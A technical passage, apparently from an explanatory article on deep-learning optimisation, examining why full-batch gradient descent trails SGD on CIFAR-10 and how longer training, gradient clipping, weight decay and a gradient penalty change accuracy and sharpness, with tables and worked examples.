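Sharpness does not always rise during training. At the lowest learning rates in that study, it ended below its initial value, even after 200,000 steps. Lower loss often goes with higher sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their work on the central flow that this is still unexplained. For the default run, the theory therefore predicts the effect of the learning rate only if ResNet-18 sharpens as the VGG did. In that case, a peak rate of 0.1 would allow it to become about four times as sharp as a rate of 0.4 would. This does not establish whether the extra sharpness would harm its accuracy.

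## What more training steps change

With ten times as many steps and a higher learning rate, full-batch GD recovers more than half of the accuracy that the default run lost. In some networks, accuracy keeps improving long after the network has fitted every training image. Whether longer training makes the solution sharper or flatter depends on the learning rate, on weight decay, and on whether the sharpness measure corrects for the size of the weights.

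### From 300 to 3,000 steps

When Geiping and colleagues extended the full-batch training of ResNet-18 from 300 to 3,000 steps, validation accuracy rose from 75.42% to 87.36% and training loss fell from 0.521 to 0.0353. The network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 97%, up from 59%. SGD's training loss was still about 20 times lower.

The longer runs also varied much more. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.23 points, compared with 0.13 for the default run, and the standard deviation of the training loss was more than half its mean. The loss spiked occasionally, so the result depended partly on whether a spike came just before the end. In a few such cases Geiping and colleagues reported the run's highest validation accuracy instead of its final one, which makes the average slightly too high.

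The 3,000-step run also used a different learning rate schedule. Its learning rate rose to 0.4 over 400 steps and then fell to about 0.11, whereas the default run's rose to 0.1 over 5 steps and then fell to zero. Summed over all steps, the learning rate was about 830, compared with 15 for the default run, or 55 times as much over ten times as many steps. The published tables include no 3,000-step run with the original peak of 0.1, so it is unknown how much of the 12-point gain came from the extra steps alone.

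Geiping and colleagues also tried extra steps at lower learning rates, training for 3,000 steps at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The spikes disappeared, but training was much slower in most cases, and none of these runs performed as well as those at 0.4.

The larger sum matters most in gently curved directions. If the loss along a direction is a parabola with curvature 0.001, the default run leaves about 86% of the original distance to the bottom and the longer run leaves about 0.03%. At curvature 0.0001, the longer run still leaves 44%, while SGD leaves 0.3%. Weight decay also has a larger effect over the longer run, where on its own it would shrink a weight to about 2% of its initial size, compared with 93% over the default run.

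The other networks improved too, some of them by much more than ResNet-18.

| Network | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | Gain in points | Still below SGD by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.42% | 87.36% | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.03% | 85.12% | 30.1 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.26% | 91.67% | 14.4 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.26% | 89.56% | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| VGG-16 | 46.95% | 89.36% | 42.4 | 5.1 |

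Random flips and crops do not explain the remaining shortfall. A 3,000-step run on a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of each image reached 88.44% accuracy, while SGD reached 95.20% on the same data. But the long run was sensitive to other details. Its accuracy was only 77.42% with batch normalisation over blocks of 32 images instead of 128.

### Beyond 3,000 steps

Once training also includes clipping and the gradient penalty, doubling its length again brings nothing.

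| Full-batch settings | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | 75.42% | 87.36% | |
| Clipping | 84.40% | 93.85% | |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | | 95.54% | 95.37% |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 | 86.28% | 95.68% | 95.68% |

Each 6,000-step figure is an average of two runs, and the small drop in the third row is about as large as the variation between runs. Between 300 and 3,000 steps, accuracy with clipping rises by about 9.4 points, with or without the penalty. Training length therefore seems to matter a lot up to some point between 300 and 3,000 steps, although the learning rates in the short runs are uncertain.

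A much longer run at a low learning rate did not make up for the lack of clipping. With the penalty on blocks of 32 but no clipping, 3,000 steps gave 91.08%. Geiping and colleagues then cut the peak rate from 0.8 to 0.08 and trained for 40,000 steps, which gave 92.19%. If the schedule kept its shape, training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, grew by only a third despite the extra steps. Each figure comes from a single run.

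### Updates instead of epochs

Hoffer and colleagues concluded from the experiments described earlier that the number of updates matters more than the number of epochs. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size because the variance of an update is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. They also clipped or normalised the gradient in the first few steps to prevent divergence.

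The table gives their results for five combinations of network and dataset besides the 44-layer residual network. The small batch had 128 images, or 256 for the wide residual network, and the large batch had 4,096. They also tested AlexNet, an older image classifier, on the larger ImageNet dataset with batches of up to 8,192 images, and reported a similar effect.

| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch, same epochs | With adjusted learning rate and normalisation | Also with the same number of updates |
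|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

In the random-walk explanation, the distance the weights travel grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because they have to get past ever higher barriers and the time needed to pass a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If full-batch GD followed this rule, 3,000 steps would carry the weights about 40% farther than 300 steps, and 117,000 steps about twice as far.

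Full-batch GD has no sampling noise to drive a random walk, but its weights can still grow logarithmically. Hoffer and colleagues cite later work by Soudry and colleagues on logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, with data that a straight boundary can separate. In that setting, the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the boundary slowly moves toward the one with the widest margin between the classes. Accuracy on new data can therefore keep improving, though very slowly, after the training error reaches zero.

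Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models to test the effect of batch size, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each size. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of steps needed to reach a target error. The benefit then shrank, and eventually larger batches saved no steps. Doubling the batch stopped exactly halving the steps at a batch size between 16 and 8,192 images, depending on the network, the data and the optimiser.

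That range suggests why the default run was so unlikely to match SGD. It takes 390 times fewer steps, so it could match SGD's progress only if perfect halving continued up to batches of 50,000 images. A run of 3,000 steps takes 39 times fewer steps than SGD, so perfect halving would have to continue only up to about 5,000 images, as it did for some of the tested networks. These comparisons are rough because SGD may not have needed all of its 117,000 steps. But Geiping and colleagues' best 3,000-step runs did match SGD, so full-batch training does not need as many updates as SGD.

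Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches did better at a fixed number of steps and smaller ones did better at a fixed number of epochs. They criticise both kinds of comparison, including the one by Hoffer and colleagues, in which the large-batch runs processed more images than the small-batch runs. They also question Keskar and colleagues' evidence that large batches have a lasting disadvantage, because those experiments probably computed batch normalisation over the whole batch and because data augmentation removed the difference.

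Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily generalise worse. This seems to conflict with the five-point drop that Smith and colleagues later measured at a fixed number of steps. But with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Shallue and colleagues could not reach their target error at batch sizes above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence. Both results fit the view that very large batches lose some useful regularisation, which an explicit substitute can replace. However, Geiping and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which You and colleagues could not tune full-batch GD to match SGD even with long training.

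### Training on after the network fits every image

In the default run, more steps help mainly because the network has not yet fitted its training images. Lyu, Li and Arora, in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022), studied what happens once a network has fitted them. They trained a version of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch GD and no data augmentation. They kept the learning rate at 0.1 and weight decay at 0.0005, and applied batch normalisation over blocks of 1,000 images.

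The network classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. By about step 47,000, test accuracy had risen to 72.0%. Around step 50,000 the training loss spiked and then returned to nearly zero within a few hundred steps. Test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%.

Lyu and colleagues connect the improvement to a fall in spherical sharpness. They had modified the network so that multiplying all its weights by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged, a property called scale invariance. Spherical sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling the weight vector to length one:

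spherical sharpness = λ₁(H(w/‖w‖)) = ‖w‖² · λ₁(H(w))

Shrinking all the weights together raises the ordinary sharpness, λ₁(H(w)), but not the spherical sharpness. Spherical sharpness corrects only for the overall scale of the weights. In a network with batch normalisation after every layer, shrinking one layer alone also leaves the function unchanged but can raise the spherical sharpness. Part of any fall in spherical sharpness could therefore come from a change in the relative sizes of the layers.

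The gradual fall in spherical sharpness before the spike accompanied a gain of only 2.9 points. The other 12.3 points came during or after the spike, which the theory does not cover. Lyu and colleagues note that such large spikes do not always reduce sharpness, and they leave open why spikes can help. A standard ResNet-20 also improved after fitting the training images at about 4,400 steps, going from 67.5% to 80.4%.

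### Why the effect needs weight decay and batch normalisation

The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always perpendicular to the weight vector, because moving along that vector does not change the loss. A gradient step therefore makes the vector longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either side. Weight decay makes it shorter:

‖wₖ₊₁‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖wₖ‖² + η²‖∇L(wₖ)‖²

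where λ is the weight decay. Only the direction of the vector affects the network's predictions, and a step of a given length turns a short vector more than a long one. The effective learning rate for the direction is about η/‖w‖².

Once the network fits its training images, the gradient becomes small and weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, which raises the effective learning rate until GD reaches the edge of stability. The weights then start jumping across the valley, which pushes them toward lower spherical sharpness. The jumps also enlarge the gradient, which increases the weights' norm and lowers the effective learning rate. When the jumps die down, weight decay raises the rate again, so the weights continue to be pushed toward flatter regions.

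Without weight decay, the norm of the weights can only grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. Training then settles in the stable regime, and the pressure to reduce spherical sharpness ends. In the VGG-11 experiment without weight decay, spherical sharpness stayed nearly constant after the first few steps, and test accuracy stopped rising at 66.4%.

Without batch normalisation, shrinking the weights changes the network's outputs, so weight decay cannot raise the effective learning rate while keeping the outputs the same. Spherical sharpness is also no longer meaningful. The unnormalised VGG-11's test accuracy was 56.8% when the network fitted the training images, and it fell to 56.3% with further training. That run also needed a lower learning rate after step 7,000 to remain stable, so normalisation was not the only difference.

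The theory predicts that the speed of flattening depends on the product of learning rate and weight decay. On a subset of 2,000 images, Lyu and colleagues found that spherical sharpness fell more slowly with less weight decay. The best accuracy within 400,000 steps was 55.1% with a weight decay of 0.0005, 51.1% with 0.00005 and 48.9% with none. When they varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10 and kept its product with weight decay fixed, accuracy stayed between 52.7% and 54.6%.

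### When longer training sharpens and when it flattens

These results are compatible with progressive sharpening, the tendency of sharpness to rise until it reaches the stability threshold, because the two findings concern different measures. At the threshold, ordinary sharpness is about 2/η, so spherical sharpness is about 2‖w‖²/η, which falls as the weights shrink. The numbers below are invented and assume a learning rate of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 20.

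| Stage of training | Length of the weight vector | Ordinary sharpness | Spherical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after fitting the data | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |
| On reaching the threshold | 50 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Later, at the threshold | 40 | 20 | 32,000 |

Between the first two rows, the network's function does not change, but its ordinary sharpness quadruples. With the weight decay used for VGG-11, this increase would take about 14,000 steps. Between the last two rows, ordinary sharpness stays level while spherical sharpness falls by about a third.

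Longer training usually raises ordinary sharpness while it is below the threshold. At the threshold, with a constant learning rate, ordinary sharpness stays roughly level as training continues. Under the same conditions, more steps can lower spherical sharpness in a network with batch normalisation and weight decay. Reducing the learning rate raises the threshold and lets ordinary sharpness grow again. Late in training with cross-entropy, the network's growing confidence in its predictions can lower ordinary sharpness at any learning rate.

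Shrinking weights cannot explain all progressive sharpening, because Cohen and colleagues observed it without weight decay, with and without batch normalisation. Lyu and colleagues' theory also assumes small learning rates and weights already close to a minimum, but their VGG-11 reached the edge of stability almost immediately. In most of their CIFAR-10 runs, the spherical sharpness stayed above its threshold instead of oscillating around it.

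The product of learning rate and weight decay, summed over the steps, gives a rough idea of how far each run could have flattened. The sum is 2.4 for VGG-11 at step 47,000. If momentum is counted as a tenfold increase in the learning rate, the sum is 0.08 for the default run of Geiping and colleagues and 4.1 for their 3,000-step run. The default run was therefore far too short for this kind of flattening, but the 3,000-step run was long enough.

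Geiping and colleagues add that the effective learning rate did not fall during the longer run, even though the nominal rate dropped from 0.4 to 0.11. If so, the norm of the weights must have fallen by about half. The limit on spherical sharpness was then at least as tight at the end as at the peak, but nobody has measured whether ResNet-18 was at that limit.

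## How gradient clipping works on the full gradient

Gradient clipping limits how far a single step can move the weights. When Geiping and colleagues added it to their 3,000-step full-batch run, the training loss fell to SGD's level and most of the remaining accuracy gap closed. They also link clipping to flatter solutions, but that link is much less certain because shorter steps can also let training continue in sharper regions.

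### The clipping rule

Clipping compares the length of the gradient with a limit c:

- If ‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ c, the step uses ∇L(w) unchanged.
- If ‖∇L(w)‖ > c, the step uses c · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖, which has the same direction and length c.

Geiping and colleagues set the clipping limit c to 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.4, a gradient of length 5 would give a step of length 2, but clipping shortens it to 0.1. A gradient of length 0.2 is below the limit, so its step stays at 0.08. These figures leave out momentum, which can lengthen the steps to about 1 when a series of clipped gradients point in the same direction.

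Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, so it has the same effect as lowering the learning rate for that one step, here from 0.4 to 0.02. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (You and Liu, 2025) points out that warm-up also limits the product of learning rate and gradient length, but by keeping the learning rate low rather than by shortening the gradient.

The right limit depends on the network. For ResNet-18, values between 0.25 and 1 all worked reasonably well. For VGG-16, whose gradients have a different scale, 0.25 was too small for training to make enough progress, so Geiping and colleagues raised it to 1. If the limit shortens nearly every step, clipping just lowers the learning rate. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) found this in a published DenseNet baseline with a limit of 1, as they report in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. The gradient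 norm was typically about 5 in mid-training, so clipping cut the learning rate to about a fifth. Raising the limit to 6 increased accuracy from 93.97% to 94.65%.

### Clipping the whole gradient or each example

In mini-batch training, clipping usually guards against the occasional batch with an extreme gradient. Full-batch GD has no such batches because it computes every gradient on the whole training set. Clipping doesn't change which points have zero gradient, since a zero gradient is never above the clipping threshold, but it may change which of these points a run reaches because it changes the path.

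Unlike clipping the full gradient, clipping each example's gradient before averaging can move the weights even when the full gradient is zero. Suppose a model has one weight and four training images, whose gradients at the current weight are 3, −1, −1 and −1. They average to zero, so ordinary GD leaves the weight unchanged. With a clipping limit of 1, the first gradient shrinks to 1 and the average becomes −0.5, so the weight moves.

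Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied this effect in a method that estimates slopes from loss values alone, without computing gradients. They clipped the estimated slope for each example. On average, this multiplies an example's gradient by

2Φ(c/‖∇ℓᵢ‖) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor is 0.68 for a gradient of length c and 0.08 for one ten times as long. Examples with long gradients therefore count for less, and training heads for a different solution.

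In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, clipping each example's gradient raised test accuracy from 80.9% to about 83%, even though the training loss was higher. Clipping the batch's average gradient gave 81.1% at best. The examples clipped most often included mislabelled and ambiguous ones. With ordinary gradients, accuracy differed little. It was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% when each example's gradient was clipped and 88.6% when the batch average was clipped.

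Reweighting of this kind cannot explain the improvement in full-batch training, because clipping the full gradient shortens every image's contribution by the same factor.

### Accuracy and training loss with clipping

The two full-batch runs in the table use the same 3,000-step schedule, with a peak learning rate of 0.4.

| ResNet-18 | Validation accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, no clipping | 87.36% ± 1.23 | 0.0353 |
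| Full batch, clipping | 93.85% ± 0.10 | 0.00173 |
| Mini-batch SGD | 95.70% ± 0.11 | 0.0017 |

Clipping raises accuracy by 6.5 points and reduces the spread between runs to one-twelfth of what it was. The clipped run fits the training images as well as SGD does, so poor fit cannot explain the remaining gap of about 1.9 points between the two.

The four other networks reach between 85.1% and 91.7% without clipping, and all end within about a tenth of a point of 92.5% with it. The gain ranges from 0.8 points for ResNet-152 to 7.4 points for ResNet-50.

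Clipping also makes training less sensitive to other settings. When batch normalisation was done over blocks of 32 images, the unclipped run's accuracy fell to 77.42%, but the clipped run still reached 93.43%. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8 barely affected the clipped run, which reached 93.75%.

Clipping is still needed when a gradient penalty is added to the loss. Without clipping, accuracy drops from 95.68% to 91.08%. Clipping did not help SGD, which reached 95.81% with the penalty alone and 93.23% with both, although the 93.23% figure comes from one run and other settings may have differed.

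### Loss spikes

The loss spikes that Geiping and colleagues link to the edge of stability are brief. The loss soon returns to its previous value and then continues to fall. The gradient is large during a spike, so an unclipped step can move the weights far, and clipping limits that distance.

Clipping does not remove the spikes. According to Geiping and colleagues, removing them would take both stronger clipping and smaller steps, and smaller steps would slow training.

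For the few runs that ended in a spike, the paper mentions two alternatives to reporting the highest validation accuracy. One is to report the accuracy at the lowest training loss, and the other is to report it at the last step whose gradient was below the clipping limit. Either would have avoided using the validation images to pick the result. Reporting the highest accuracy probably favours the unclipped runs, which are more likely to end in a large spike, so it should make the gain from clipping look smaller.

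Lower learning rates prevent spikes, but Geiping and colleagues could not match the results of a learning rate of 0.4 with lower rates in 3,000 steps, even with clipping. In one case the validation loss also showed some overfitting.

They tried other published remedies for large-batch training as well.

| Change to the 3,000-step run | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.36% ± 1.23 |
| Label smoothing | 85.94% ± 8.80 |
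| Weight decay on convolutional and fully connected layers only | 85.99% ± 3.48 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on the full gradient | 68.77% ± 17.71 |
| Clipping | 93.85% ± 0.10 |

One run at 70% lowered the average for label smoothing, and the other runs averaged 90.34%. Adding label smoothing to clipping brought no further gain.

SAM did poorly even though it is designed to find flat solutions. But this result is for one version of SAM, and a different search radius might have worked better. None of the three failed remedies limits the length of a step, and all three left a large spread between runs, which suggests that they did not fix the instability.

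### Bouncing instead of diverging

A quadratic loss with one weight shows how clipping keeps training stable. The loss L(w) = ½ · 10w² has a curvature of 10. With a learning rate of 0.4 and no momentum, the stability threshold is 5, so ordinary GD diverges, multiplying the weight by 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3 at each step. Clipping the gradient at 0.25 limits each step to a length of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

| Step | Weight without clipping | Weight with clipping |
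|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 5 | −2.43 | −0.03 |

The first step is the same in both columns because the gradient is only 0.1, which is too small to be clipped. After that, clipping limits each step to 0.1, and the weight alternates between −0.03 and 0.07. If the weight starts far away, at 1.03, it approaches zero in steps of 0.1 and then alternates between 0.03 and −0.07.

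The bounce spans at most the learning rate times c, however high the curvature is. But the weight does not reach the minimum, and the loss alternates between 0.0045 and 0.0245. Lowering the learning rate to 0.1 raises the threshold to 20, and the weight then settles at the minimum within a few steps. The schedule of Geiping and colleagues similarly ends at a learning rate of about 0.11.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

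Standard theory assumes a single upper limit on curvature and chooses a learning rate that is safe everywhere. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, instead let the limit grow with the gradient:

‖H(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L(w)‖

where ‖H(w)‖ is the size of the largest Hessian eigenvalue, positive or negative, and L₀ and L₁ are constants.

For example, the loss ¼w⁴ has slope w³ and curvature 3w², so its curvature is unbounded, but it satisfies the condition with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1. Starting from w = 10, GD with a fixed learning rate diverges unless the rate is below 0.02. At w = 0.1, that rate removes only about 0.02% of the remaining distance per step. With clipping at 0.25, a learning rate of 1 is safe. The weight moves from 10 to 0.5 in 38 clipped steps, and the steps after that are unclipped. At w = 0.1, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance.

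Zhang and colleagues prove that clipped GD can be arbitrarily faster than GD with a fixed learning rate. With a fixed learning rate, the worst-case number of steps needed to bring the gradient's length below a small ε grows almost in proportion to M, the largest gradient length among points whose loss is no higher than at the start. Their bound for clipped GD does not depend on M. If L₀ and L₁ are both 1, ε is 0.01 and the loss starts 1 above its lowest possible value, clipped GD needs at most about 200,000 steps. For M = 100,000, GD with a fixed learning rate needs at least 9.9 million steps in the worst case. For M = 100, the two bounds do not show that clipping is faster.

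Their measurements only partly support the condition for image classifiers. Curvature and gradient length rose together in a language model, but not in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard settings. The correlation appeared in the ResNet when they used clipping and a learning rate of 5. They suggest that clipping lets training pass through regions of high curvature, whereas unclipped training needs a low learning rate and stays in regions where the curvature varies little. Clipped mini-batch training still matched the test accuracy of SGD with momentum.

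*High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that tightened this theory for convex losses, whose local minima are all global. After K steps, for large enough K, clipped GD without noise comes within roughly L₀R²/K of the lowest loss, where R is the initial distance to a minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, and these bounds describe how fast training lowers the loss, not whether the final solution is flat.

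### Drift toward lower sharpness

Normalised GD gives every step the same length s, whatever the length of the gradient:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − s ∇L(wₖ)/‖∇L(wₖ)‖

When the gradient's norm exceeds c, clipped GD takes the same step as normalised GD with step length s = ηc. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves that normalised GD moves toward minima with lower sharpness.

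They first analyse a quadratic loss with many weights. The weights end up bouncing between two points a distance s apart along the steepest eigenvector, unless they have no component along it. The clipped example above ends in the same kind of bounce.

They then consider a loss whose minima form a connected surface. The weights bounce across this surface and slowly move along it, by about

(s²/4) · ∇ log λ₁

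per step in the direction that lowers the sharpness λ₁.

One illustration is the loss (1 + x²)y². Every point with y = 0 is a minimum with sharpness 2(1 + x²), so the flattest minimum is at x = 0. The slope along x is 2xy², so gradient descent moves x toward zero whether y is positive or negative. With steps of length 0.1 from x = 1 and y = 0.05, y jumps between about 0.05 and −0.05 while x falls, at first by 0.0025 per step. After about 214 steps, x is 0.5 and the sharpness has fallen from 4 to 2.5.

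The theorem requires a very small step length, a smooth loss and a top eigenvalue strictly larger than the second. The proof also occasionally adds tiny random noise, although the predictions held without it in experiments. ResNet-18 uses ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and Geiping and colleagues train it with momentum, which the theorem does not cover. Cross-entropy also fits the assumptions poorly. Without weight decay, a network that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, so there is no surface of exact minima.

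Normalised GD also differs from clipped GD in that it never settles. Its effective learning rate s/‖∇L‖ grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, while the effective rate of clipped GD never exceeds η. Zhang and colleagues show that clipped and normalised GD are equivalent up to a factor of two in step size, but their version of normalised GD adds a constant to the gradient length in the denominator, which also keeps its effective rate bounded. Their equivalence therefore does not extend the theorem of Arora and colleagues to clipped GD.

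The loss (1 + x²)y² shows the difference. Clipped GD with a learning rate of 0.4 and a clipping limit of 0.25 also takes steps of at most 0.1, but it has a stability threshold of 5. From x = 1 and y = 0.05, where the sharpness is 4, no step is long enough to be clipped. The jumps die out and x stops at about 0.997. From x = 2, where the sharpness is 10, the weights drift toward flatter minima, but only until the sharpness is just below 5. In this example, clipping cannot push the sharpness much below the threshold set by the learning rate.

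### Does clipping flatten the solution?

A shorter step can cross a sharper region without increasing the loss. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw et al., 2026) shows that a gradient descent step lowers the loss only if a weighted average of the curvature along the step is below 2 divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.4, this limit is 5. If clipping shortens a gradient of length 5 to 0.25, the effective learning rate falls to 0.02 and the limit rises to 100.

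Clipping can also weaken self-stabilisation, in which wide jumps across a valley push GD toward lower sharpness. In the earlier example with the loss ½sx² − s and a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature s stayed near the threshold of 20 because the jumps grew until they carried x more than 1.41 from the valley floor. A clipping limit of 5 keeps x within about 0.25 of the floor. Starting from x = 0.2 and s = 20, the curvature then reaches 40 after about 310 steps and keeps rising.

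This result does not contradict the theorem of Arora and colleagues. On a surface of minima, no slope moves the weights toward sharper regions, so even small jumps produce a drift toward flatter regions. Earlier in training, progressive sharpening can be stronger than that drift. Which effect is stronger depends on the clipping limit, the learning rate and the shape of the loss.

A separate theory, from *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025), shows that clipped SGD spends almost all its time in wide minima if the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. When the noise was light-tailed, SGD stayed trapped in sharp minima with or without clipping. Full-batch GD has no sampling noise, and averaging over 50,000 images leaves little noise from the random flips and crops, so the theory does not apply.

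The direct evidence that clipping flattens full-batch solutions is a loss slice along one random direction. Such a slice mainly reflects average curvature and could easily miss a high top eigenvalue. The clipped model also fits its training images much better, typically giving the correct class a probability of 99.8%, compared with about 97% without clipping. For cross-entropy, this difference lowers the curvature with respect to the correct class's score by a factor of about 19, which alone could make the slice look flatter.

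Weight size also complicates comparisons of raw sharpness. Under batch normalisation, larger weights reduce the curvature even if the network computes the same function. Geiping and colleagues report the training loss with and without the weight-decay term, and the difference is proportional to the squared length of the weights. This difference is 0.0062 for the unclipped run and 0.0153 for the clipped one, so the squared length is about 2.5 times as large with clipping. For SGD the difference is 0.0959, which implies still larger weights.

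Sharpness was not measured in the ResNet-18 runs, but Gilmer and colleagues tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a DenseNet trained on mini-batches with warm-up and clipping. It fell sharply early in training, then hovered around 2 divided by the learning rate. When they started the same network from weights chosen for low curvature, the eigenvalue soon followed nearly the same path, so the learning rate seems to have set the sharpness in both runs. If this also holds for full-batch training, ResNet-18 should end up with similar sharpness with and without clipping, because both runs used the same learning rate schedule. But Gilmer and colleagues did not compare the DenseNet with an otherwise identical unclipped run, so their measurement does not isolate the effect of clipping.

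To test whether clipping flattens the solution, researchers would need to track the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in pairs of full-batch runs that start from the same weights and differ only in clipping. They would need to compare the runs at equal training loss and correct for the size of the weights. Gilmer and colleagues used about 40 Hessian-vector products for each estimate on most of their image models, which on the full training set would take roughly as much computation as a hundred training steps. Lower corrected sharpness in the clipped runs would support the claim that clipping flattens the solution. Equal or higher sharpness would mean that clipping helps by keeping training stable, and that the flatter slice comes from a better fit or from directions other than the one with the highest curvature.

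## The gradient penalty that closes the remaining gap

With clipping, full-batch GD fits the training images as closely as SGD does, but its validation accuracy is still only 93.85%, compared with 95.70% for SGD. Geiping and colleagues closed this gap by adding a gradient penalty to the loss, a term that grows with the squared length of gradients computed on small blocks of the training set. They based the penalty on a theory that SGD behaves as if its loss contained such a term.

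### The hidden term in full-batch GD

Continuous descent, the limit of infinitely small steps, follows the slope of the loss at every moment. A GD step keeps going in the direction of the slope at its starting point, so it ends slightly off that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that GD more closely follows continuous descent on a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

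To see where the extra term comes from, let continuous descent on the original loss run for a time η. It takes the weights to approximately

w − η∇L(w) + ½η² H∇L(w)

where the last term reflects the change in slope along the way. A GD step ends at w − η∇L(w), without the last term. For continuous descent to end there too, the loss needs an extra term that cancels ½η² H∇L(w). Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², that extra term is (η/4)‖∇L‖². The mismatch per step then shrinks from order η² to order η³.

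For example, with the loss ½ · 10w² and a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent step multiplies the weight by 0.9. Continuous descent multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified one.

The hidden term can lead GD to a flatter minimum. In the model with loss L = ½(ab − 1)², the squared length of the gradient is 2(a² + b²)L, so at a given loss the term grows with a² + b². At a minimum, a² + b² is also the sharpness. Starting from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5, continuous descent ends at a sharpness of 4.84, while GD with a learning rate of 0.05 ends at 4.03. Instability does not cause this difference, because the stability threshold at that learning rate is 40.

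The hidden term vanishes wherever the full gradient is zero, so it can change the route to a minimum but, as Barrett and Dherin note, does not help GD escape from one. They also added the term to the loss explicitly, which allows a stronger effect than a stable learning rate can produce. In a first test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy by more than 12 points.

The formula holds only for moderate learning rates. Near the stability threshold, gradient descent jumps back and forth across a valley, which continuous descent cannot do on any loss. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to the runs of Geiping and colleagues, where loss spikes suggest that training was close to the threshold.

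### Why mini-batches strengthen it

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding term for SGD. Suppose an epoch has m mini-batches, with gradients g₁, …, g_m and Hessians H₁, …, H_m at the starting weights. By the time SGD reaches mini-batch j, each earlier mini-batch k has moved the weights by about −ηg_k, which changes the gradient of mini-batch j by −ηH_j g_k. Over the epoch, these changes shift the weights by η² times the sum of H_j g_k over all pairs with k before j.

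If the order of the mini-batches is random, each pair has this order half the time, so the average shift is ½η² times the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k. Continuous descent over the same time gives the same sum plus the terms with j = k. SGD lacks those terms because it uses each mini-batch only once per epoch. To account for the difference, the modified loss has to be

L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m)[‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_m‖²]

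The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the bracketed sum divided by m is

‖∇L‖² + average of ‖g_k − ∇L‖²

Full-batch GD has only the first part, while SGD also has the second, which penalises weights where the gradients from different parts of the training set point in different directions.

In the earlier example of four training images with gradients 3, −1, −1 and −1, the full gradient is zero, and so is the full-batch term. Any split into two blocks of two gives block gradients of 1 and −1, whose average square is 1. With single images, the average square is 3. For random blocks of B images out of N, the variance part is on average

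(N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ/B

where Γ is the mean squared distance between the gradients of single images and the full gradient. Reducing the block size from 128 to 32 makes this part about four times as large.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 1/512, explicitly adding the gradient penalty to the loss raised test accuracy. The best value to use in place of η in the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it.

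In another experiment, they made 16 small updates on each mini-batch before moving to the next. For the same total movement per mini-batch, this leaves the sampling noise about the same but makes the hidden term 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, which suggests that the benefit of SGD in this network came from its finite steps rather than from the amount of noise.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of mini-batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In the SGD baseline of Geiping and colleagues, this product reaches 39. The theory also describes the average over all mini-batch orders rather than a single run, and it leaves out momentum.

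### Adding the penalty on fixed blocks

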